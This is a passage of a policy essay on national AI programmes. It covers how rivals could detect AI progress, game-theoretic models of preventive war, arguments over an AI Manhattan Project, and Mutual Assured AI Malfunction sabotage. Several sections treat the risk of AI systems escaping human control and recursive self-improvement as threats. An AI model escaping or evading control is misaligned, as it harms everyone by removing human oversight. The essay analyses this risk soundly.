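Such an acceleration seems to have happened in 2026, and outsiders know about it mainly because companies decided to tell them. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 on the first disclosure, in which OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. A foreign government could check the mathematics and conclude that the model was extremely capable, but it could not tell from the proofs how long OpenAI had had the model or how much computing power the model needed.

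OpenAI revealed more on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text piece by piece, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. If a model always gave the correct next piece a probability *p*, its loss would be:

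loss = −ln *p*

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 had about 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The differences look small, but the models make such predictions constantly, and each improvement reflects something they have learned about the text.

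Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The 13 models' losses on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but would take one year at the new rate.

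A rival could not have worked this out from OpenAI's buildings. Even outside specialists had been unsure whether pretraining had stalled, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes the figures as finally some information on the question from a closed laboratory. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that laboratories rarely share such data. Both companies hope that sharing it could help developers agree on limits.

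But a spy who stole only the loss figures could have been badly misled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that these figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mostly through later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward the model for good results.

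The cause of the 2026 acceleration is also uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains it. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI was working through a backlog and progress could slow again, but if AI is speeding up the research instead, progress could keep accelerating. The same curve is consistent with both forecasts, and a frightened rival may assume that the acceleration will continue.

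METR had much better access at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, test results and the use of AI. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

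The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign intelligence service could try to steal the redacted evidence, but it might still not learn the answer, because METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too.

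The public evidence allows at least two more interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace, but that unreleased models rule this out. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks the change is visible without the unreleased models but may have an ordinary cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later.

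Small choices of wording can also mislead an outside reader. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just under two and adding that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

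These cases support a moderate version of Arnold's worry about speed. He mentions the possibility of a breakthrough in "minutes, hours, or days", and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed anything that fast. But the change in OpenAI's loss dates from about February 2026, and a rival that relied on publication would have learned of it nine months later, after OpenAI had released several stronger models.

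### Many laboratories, and the need to spy

Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and more in allied countries, and China also has several. In January 2025, when attention was on DeepSeek, another Chinese start-up, Moonshot, had a reasoning model that was nearly as good. Clark's *Import AI 398* lists scores on a difficult mathematics competition of 79.8 for DeepSeek's R1, 77.5 for Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. Moonshot did not release its model for download, and described its training in less detail than DeepSeek did. An intelligence service that assigned all its China analysts to DeepSeek could easily have missed it.

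A literal Manhattan Project for AI would make it easier for a rival to tell what the programme is for and how far along it is. If a government gathered the best researchers and most of the chips into one organisation, foreign spies would have fewer places to look. Spies would find it hardest to judge purpose and progress when many companies compete, or when a state scatters a covert programme.

Recruitment could reveal such a gathering of talent, but only if the rival watches the right people. Lohn says China uses schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program to attract researchers from abroad, so American agencies have a reason to monitor who leaves for China. Monitoring departures would have revealed little about DeepSeek, because its technical staff had studied and trained almost entirely in China, according to CSIS. Public remarks by employees can also help, as Brockman's did for gw, though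 companies use such remarks to attract investors.

Comparing released models shows roughly how far along each country is. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts the gap at three to six months and notes that Epoch AI's estimate is nearer seven. It also quotes the security specialist Carlos Perez, who warns that China operates non-public models whose abilities outsiders can hardly see. American companies also have unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

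That leaves espionage. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, was not available to the public. Lohn told the Commission that month that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. But a spy who steals a model to assess it also acquires it. The Soviet agents at Los Alamos likewise informed Moscow of American progress by handing over the design of the bomb.

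A foreign government may question a public model to measure its abilities, but a developer can also use the answers to train a copy, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of doing. The company that runs the model cannot easily tell which is happening. Arnold makes the same point about spying in general, and adds that states have an incentive to spread false information that makes them look less advanced. His fourth problem seems to me the hardest of the four to solve with better techniques, because the most informative kinds of observation are also the most useful to a competitor.

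### How much should another sign count?

Intelligence services rarely find proof of a covert programme. They collect signs that each make one somewhat more likely, and have to decide when the combined evidence is strong enough. Under Bayes' rule, a service updates on a sign by multiplying the odds that a programme exists by how many times more likely the sign would be with a programme than without one.

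Suppose analysts start with a 2% probability that a country has a covert AGI programme. In 1,000 comparable situations, 20 would involve a programme and 980 would not. The analysts then see a sign, such as a large purchase of chips through intermediaries, that appears in 50% of cases with a programme and 5% of cases without one, so it is ten times as likely when there is a programme. A second sign, such as the sudden disappearance of well-known researchers from public view, appears at the same rates.

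| What the analysts see | Cases with a programme | Cases without one | Probability of a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| First sign | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Both signs, if independent | 5 | 2.45 | 67% |
| Both signs, if an innocent cause often produces both | 5 | 19.6 | 20% |

Even when a government sees one sign that is ten times more likely if a programme exists, there is probably no programme, because innocent cases far outnumber programmes to begin with. A government that treated the first sign as proof would raise 49 false alarms and miss 10 of the 20 programmes. If it waited for both signs, it would raise two or three false alarms but miss 15 programmes. It can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, or reduce both by finding better signs.

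The jump to 67% depends on the signs being independent in the innocent cases, meaning that the first sign does not make the second more likely. Real signs are seldom independent in this way. A country building a secret military communications centre, for example, might both buy chips through intermediaries and tell researchers to stop talking in public. The last row assumes that 40% of the innocent cases with the first sign also have the second, so the second sign raises the probability only from 17% to 20%.

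A command centre would explain all the signs at Beijing Military City, so they are not independent evidence. Several news reports may likewise depend on one anonymous official, and a government that wants to deceive its rivals can plant several matching clues. Moscow had better evidence when Fuchs and Hall separately supplied the same bomb design.

Not finding a sign is also evidence. If analysts looked for the first sign and did not find it, the probability would fall from 2% to about 1%, because half of the programmes would have shown it. The fall would be smaller if programmes usually hid the sign, but a thorough search that found nothing should still reassure the analysts a little, as long as programmes sometimes failed to hide it.

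The result also depends on the analyst's starting probability, and nobody has measured how often countries run covert AGI programmes. An analyst who starts at 20% would reach 71% after the first sign, while one who starts at 0.2% would reach only 2%. The two could therefore give their governments opposite advice even if they agreed on every fact about the chips.

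## What makes a national AI programme destabilising?

A government that is sure a rival has a large AI programme could do nothing, speed up its own work, sabotage the programme or go to war. A programme is destabilising if it makes rivals more likely to race recklessly, sabotage it or fight. This depends on how rivals react, so a government can run a destabilising programme without meaning any harm.

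In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. They have secrets about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to mislead each other. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement. Better intelligence about a rival's data centres and models could reduce the danger from secrets, but it would not make the rival's promises more reliable.

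### The commitment problem

Suppose Beijing expects AI to make the United States much stronger within a few years. Washington could offer China a generous settlement now, perhaps over Taiwan or trade. But a stronger America could later demand better terms, and no higher authority could hold it to the original ones. This is called a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. China might therefore prefer to fight while its chances are better.

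In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. The two governments can fight even when they agree exactly on how power is shifting and understand each other's aims perfectly. So even complete openness about an AI programme's size and progress would not solve this problem.

Fearon's example is July 1914, when German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growing power caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in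 particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

### When would an attack pay?

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large the shift in power has to be. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each state values next year at a fraction δ of this year, so receiving 1 every year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). A war settles the matter permanently, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state would win now with probability *p*, but from next year its chance falls by Δ. War costs it *c* a year. If it fights now, it can expect:

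(p − c) / (1 − δ)

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole 1. From next year the rising state will concede only just enough to make war not worth fighting, which is p − Δ − c a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + δ(p − Δ − c) / (1 − δ)

Fighting is better when the value of fighting exceeds the value of waiting. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for preventive war:

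δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)

The declining state gains at most 1 − *p* + *c* this year by waiting, where *p* is its chance of winning a war now and *c* is its cost of fighting. But it loses Δ, the drop in its chance of winning, in every later year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the gain is at most 0.7 and the later losses add up to 9Δ, so attacking is better if Δ is more than about 0.08. A state with an even chance of winning today would therefore attack if it expected its chance to drop below about 42% next year.

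The result depends heavily on the government's patience. If δ were 0.99, a fall of less than one percentage point would be enough, but if δ were 0.5, no fall would be large enough because the government would care too little about later years.

The speed of a shift in power also matters, often more than its total size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states would save by avoiding war. In the example above, if the declining state's chance of winning fell by 30 points in one year, it would do better by fighting. If it fell by three points a year for ten years, the rising state could keep the peace by conceding enough each year to make up for that year's loss, starting with 57% of what they were dividing.

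The 8-point figure depends heavily on which state keeps the gains from peace. Fearon assumes the rising state makes the demands and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. If war destroys 20% of what they are dividing, and δ and *p* stay the same, the declining state attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 33 points. A rising state could therefore prevent some wars by leaving more of the gains from peace to its rival, if the rival believed this would last.

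Powell later questioned, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, whether such large shifts happen often. He called the size of the shift that the theory requires "substantively suspect", partly because a state that is falling behind can spend more on its forces. A state falling behind in AI could also buy more chips or copy its rival's methods. The model is useful for comparing features of a programme, but it cannot predict the probability of war between the United States and China.

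### What nuclear retaliation changes

A cost of *c* = 0.2 a year is mild. With δ = 0.9, it means that a war costs the declining state as much as two years of everything in dispute. A nuclear war would cost far more, but raising *c* has an odd effect in the model:

| Yearly cost of war (*c*) | Smallest fall in the chance of winning that makes war pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points |
| 0.2 | 8 points |
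| 0.39 | 10 points |
| 0.4 or more | None: war never pays |

Higher costs of war make little difference up to 0.4, because the rival knows how costly war would be and offers the declining state less if it waits. But the rival cannot leave it with less than nothing, so the formula stops working once *p* − Δ − *c* falls below zero. Waiting is then worth exactly 1, and war is the better choice only if *c* is below *p* − (1 − δ), which is 0.4 here. If a nuclear war were certain to follow an attack, *c* would be far above this limit and no shift in power could make the attack worthwhile.

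Retaliation is not certain, however, especially after a limited attack. Suppose that a conventional war causes a loss of 0.2 a year and that nuclear war would add 10, which is ten times the value of everything in dispute. The expected loss stays below 0.4 only if the chance of escalation is less than 2%.

Governments have run much larger risks. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and one in two. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the same crisis to argue that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

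The model can accommodate this, because *c* measures the cost of war relative to what is in dispute. If a government believed that losing an AI race would be ten times as bad as losing an ordinary dispute, the same physical damage would count for a tenth as much, and the highest acceptable chance of escalation would rise from 2% to 38%. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines one such premise, that if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect either the Communist Party to lose power or the country to stop being a great power. Whether nuclear weapons keep the peace therefore depends on whether a programme seems to threaten something its rival values almost as much as survival.

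### Six features, from most to least destabilising

The model is an account of how different features of a programme could provoke an attack. The order in the table is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody has measured these effects.

| Feature | Why it makes an attack more attractive | Inherent or chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| A large, fast shift in power | The rival loses more by waiting | Mostly inherent, but spending can speed it up |
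| A threat to nuclear forces | The rival could lose its means of retaliation | Partly chosen |
| No way to reassure | The rival cannot rely on any settlement | Mostly inherent |
| A declared aim of dominance | The rival expects to lose more | Chosen |
| A risk of losing control of the AI | Waiting is dangerous even if the rival trusts the government | Inherent risk, but a government chooses how much to accept |
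| Military direction | The rival is more likely to expect military use | Chosen |

*A large, fast shift in power* comes first because the commitment problem requires one. The rival's expectation of a shift matters, even if it is unrealistic. Karl Mueller makes this point about attacks on AI projects in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published by the research organisation RAND. A government that feared a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, even if AI could never enable one.

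*A threat to nuclear forces* could remove the strongest restraint on war. The US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines, for example, would deter attack only because enemies could not find them. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress, and the navy would still be waiting to deploy the last of the twelve submarines. The science would already be fifty years ahead of what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service.

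Such a threat could also encourage preemptive action. In Fearon's model, no peace is stable if striking first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage rarely causes war by itself, but it leaves less room for a settlement. A government can't control every discovery that general AI makes possible, but it can decide whether to fund submarine-tracking research or missile defence, and whether to put them in the same programme.

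A shift in power becomes a commitment problem when a country has no way to reassure its rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe two difficulties the United States would face if it wanted to promise never to threaten another country's survival. A penalty for breaking the promise might be large today but trivial once AI had made the United States much richer and stronger. America's leaders or their aims might also change, so even a rival that completely trusted the current president could worry about the next one.

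Patell and Guest think a rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use it to destroy its rivals. Suppose China would lose 30 points if all three were true, and thinks each has a 50% chance of being true given the others. Its expected loss is 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 4 points, which is below the 8 points at which war becomes worthwhile in the example. If China became certain that any two were true, its expected loss would be 15 points.

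*A declared aim of dominance* removes one of those doubts. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated goal of "global AI dominance". These phrases may be meant for voters or Congress, but a rival government has to consider that they might be sincere. The goal also leads that government to believe more is at stake, so it may accept a greater risk of escalation.

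*A risk of losing control* of the AI could alarm a rival that expected no attack and trusted the government's intentions. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war would fall by only 5 percentage points next year, too little to justify fighting. If it also believed there was more than an 11% chance that the AI would escape control and leave both countries with nothing, attacking would be the better choice, provided that it ended the danger. The government running the programme would also want to avoid that outcome, so the risk is a reason to fight only if the two disagree about it or one is willing to gamble. A government that took the danger very seriously might rank this risk above the others. Rendall and colleagues expect most policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which they say makes an accident more likely but a preventive war less likely.

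*Military direction* makes only a limited difference, because rivals may expect military use anyway. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a program from the British-based company DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. But military control would still remove one reason for rivals to show restraint. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", and a programme run by an army would not look harmless.

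By these tests, the Genesis Mission looks much less destabilising than the project the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. The technology might be the same, but the Commission's project would add a declared race to AGI and military priority for supplies.

### The case against an AI Manhattan Project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state seeking dominance through AI would threaten its rivals' survival if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone, itself included, if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project whether they expected it to succeed or fail. The paper's proposed system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is based on the threat of such sabotage.

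Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state might have far better drones or cyberweapons that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could also find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down its missiles. In terms of the model, subnuclear dominance would shift power but leave the state exposed to the damage of a nuclear war. A strategic monopoly would end the rival's ability to inflict that damage, so the rival would have to act before the state achieved one.

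As evidence that leaders consider preventive attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither. These cases show that governments and their critics think about such attacks, but also that a government can decide against one even when the threat is very serious.

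Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about reckless racing. They warn, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by people who want to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that a race is extremely dangerous if both assumptions are true, but they do not argue that either is true.

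One danger is war. If Washington believes that a Chinese superintelligence would be intolerable, Beijing has the same reason to fear an American one. Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a significant risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals do not realise how important superintelligence is, in which case they are not racing and there is no need to race them.
- It hides how close it is to success, which they consider unlikely because of the buildings, energy, supply chains and researchers involved.
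- Its rivals think they can win, which means the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman are right that a state could hardly hide a frontier programme's main sites, but its progress is easier to hide. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose its faster pretraining for nine months. A rival might therefore know that a programme was large without knowing when it was about to succeed. This leaves more room for secrecy than they allow, though a rival that can see the sites but not the progress may also act early to be safe.

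Espionage creates another dilemma. Rivals who can steal the project's research can keep pace at little cost, which erases the lead, but rivals who can't steal it have a stronger reason to attack.

The racers' own assumptions also make loss of control more likely. For one state to gain a decisive advantage, its AI would have to improve so fast that rivals had no time to respond. That would also leave its developers little time to keep it under control, and methods for controlling one generation of AI might not work on the next. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a project meant to defend democracy might end it, because whoever controlled an AI that could overpower foreign armies could probably also overthrow their own government.

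Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too:

10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q), so q > 1/9

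They argue from this that states could cooperate even if they could check on each other only imperfectly. But they also assume that a rival's decisive advantage would threaten a state's survival, so a payoff of 0 seems too mild for a state that holds back while its rival gains one. If that outcome were worth −50, the state would need to be more than 86% confident that its rival would also hold back. Their argument that both sides would prefer restraint still holds, but restraint would require much more trust than in their example.

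### What supporters can reply

Some supporters believe that a large American lead would prevent war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use a "healthy lead" to spend extra time on safety and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would not attack while the United States was getting ahead. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

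In Fearon's model, a lead deters once it exists. After power has shifted, the weaker state accepts worse terms because fighting would be worse still. The danger comes earlier, when that state can see the shift coming and still has a reasonable chance in a war. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore much stronger for a lead that America already has than for one it announces in advance.

Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the RAND collection. She thinks the main danger comes from a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals' AI can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that fast competition makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument addresses miscalculation, but speed makes the commitment problem worse because the same shift in power happens in fewer years.

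War may also be less likely than *Superintelligence Strategy* or *The Manhattan Trap* implies. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, point out that superintelligence is still theoretical, that an attack might not destroy the programme and that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about the risk of preventive conflict, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end and RAND's Zachary Burdette and colleagues near the low end.

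A rival may race whatever Washington does, in which case restraint would only lose America the race. Katzke and Futerman accept this logic. In one of their examples, America sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control of it or dominate America. A government that cared only about national survival would build it.

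The reply therefore depends on what China would do. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but may start if it becomes convinced that America is racing. Specialists on China disagree about its aims. If China is undecided, a declared American Manhattan Project could provoke the race that the project was meant to win. If China already has a serious programme, the argument for a competing American one is much stronger, but a close race with no time for safety is also much more likely.

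Many experts doubt that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage. Fearon wrote in the RAND collection that AGI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's weapons without having tested the plan in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect systems from networks. Armed forces may also be slow to use what AI offers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that new capabilities are no use to an organisation that cannot absorb them.

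The fast progress of AI in 2026 does not refute this, because a weapon designed faster must still be built, tested and deployed. Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual change would probably prevent a decisive advantage, since rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. But if they and Fearon are right, the main reason to start a Manhattan Project disappears, and so does the main reason to attack one. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes the same point about nuclear deterrence, arguing that the winner of the race will not rule the world unless AGI undermines deterrence, in which case the world is in grave danger whoever wins.

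Even so, leaders may act on a mistaken belief that AGI would give them a decisive advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that states could be driven into an all-out race if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. A government that announced an AI Manhattan Project would strengthen that expectation, because it would be spending enormous sums on the assumption that such a lead was possible.

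Supporters can also argue that one project would be easier to protect from spies than a dozen competing companies. It could vet its staff, disconnect its most sensitive computers from the internet and keep its best models in a few guarded buildings. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would be enough, since even the original Manhattan Project leaked to Moscow. They also expect strict security to deter some of the best researchers. Other countries could also see strict security as preparation for an attack.

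Their dilemma about espionage applies here too. The better a project protects its secrets, the less a rival can rely on theft to keep up, and the more reason the rival has to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme centralisation would leave the programme more vulnerable to a single military strike. A government could reduce that risk by spreading the work over many sites, but it would have more buildings and people to guard and would lose much of the security centralisation was meant to provide.

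## Would rivals sabotage a programme they could see?

Governments have bombed and hacked each other's nuclear programmes, but none has openly attacked a rival's AI programme to slow it down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), think such attacks will become likely as a country nears superintelligence. They also think the threat of attack could keep the peace.

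### How MAIM would work

Rivals would have reason to sabotage an attempt to build superintelligence whether they expected the attempt to succeed or the system to escape control. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much to gain from racing for dominance, because its rivals would disable its project before it succeeded.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are easy targets. The best models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

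The attacks would start small and become more severe if the rival carried on:

1. Espionage, to find out how far the rival has got.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or hiring criminals to cut a site's fibre-optic cables.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
4. Missile or drone strikes on data centres and their power supply.
5. Attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

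Each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next one. In the essay for the think tank IAPS, Oscar Delaney adds two more extreme steps: murdering leading researchers, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the country. He thinks a government is much less likely to take the extreme steps than the mild ones.

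Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose measures to stop this from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, and how. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and let rivals inspect them. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a threat. Delaney adds that governments wanting MAIM to work should stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch their projects and disrupt them by hacking, without needing missiles.

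MAIM is both a forecast that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they make the arrangement last. A government could believe the forecast and still prefer to defend its data centres.

### An unclear red line

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because a missile launch is a single event that satellites and radar can detect. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI has no equivalent. If the United States approaches superintelligence through many small improvements, perhaps none of them alone would justify an attack.

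Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave rivals time to respond.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives David Abecassis's own views, objects that this line comes about as late as possible. If recursion went faster than expected, a rival would have almost no time to respond. A model that is good at ordinary programming is probably also good at AI research, so a developer could cross the line without building anything new. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 supports this objection, because it puts the company between ordinary programming help and full recursion. METR had staff inside the company and still found the evidence hard to interpret. A foreign government would find it harder still,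 as Arnold argued in AI Frontiers.

Abecassis also finds the argument for MAIM circular. Its supporters say the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections, but a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has tried to take down the American power grid. But a vague threat works best against an act that is unmistakable once it has happened. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, while secret AI research could go unnoticed.

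Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can observe both far more easily than they can observe research. But with the line there, governments would have to give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI.

### What sabotage did to nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes have usually bought time, though how much is often in dispute.

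On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a publicly known French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. Israel's government said the raid had stopped Iraq from getting a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq's weapons effort had been drifting before the attack and that Saddam Hussein then backed a much larger secret one. Foreign intelligence services missed most of it until inspectors entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

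Israel's attack on Syria went better for the attacker. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert. Israel did not admit the raid for more than ten years, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so neither government had to respond in public. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it built another reactor.

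Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. MIRI estimates that it damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The strikes also made the remaining programme harder to see, because Iran then restricted international inspections and inspectors could no longer confirm where more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium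 was. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call "preemption". "Prevention" is more accurate, since Iran had no nuclear weapon and so could not have been about to use one.

### Would delay be enough?

AI developers can recover from some kinds of sabotage more easily than Iran could. They measure a model's performance constantly during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they save copies along the way. MIRI concludes that corrupting a training run would at most force them to go back to the last good copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, and both countries' projects continue, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

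In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that a rival's threat to destroy a government's AI project gives that government little reason to stop. It would lose about as much by stopping as it would if the rival destroyed the project, and if it continues it might succeed. To change this, the rival would have to threaten something beyond the project, such as power stations or military bases. Abecassis makes the same point and warns that these broader threats are much more likely to lead to war.

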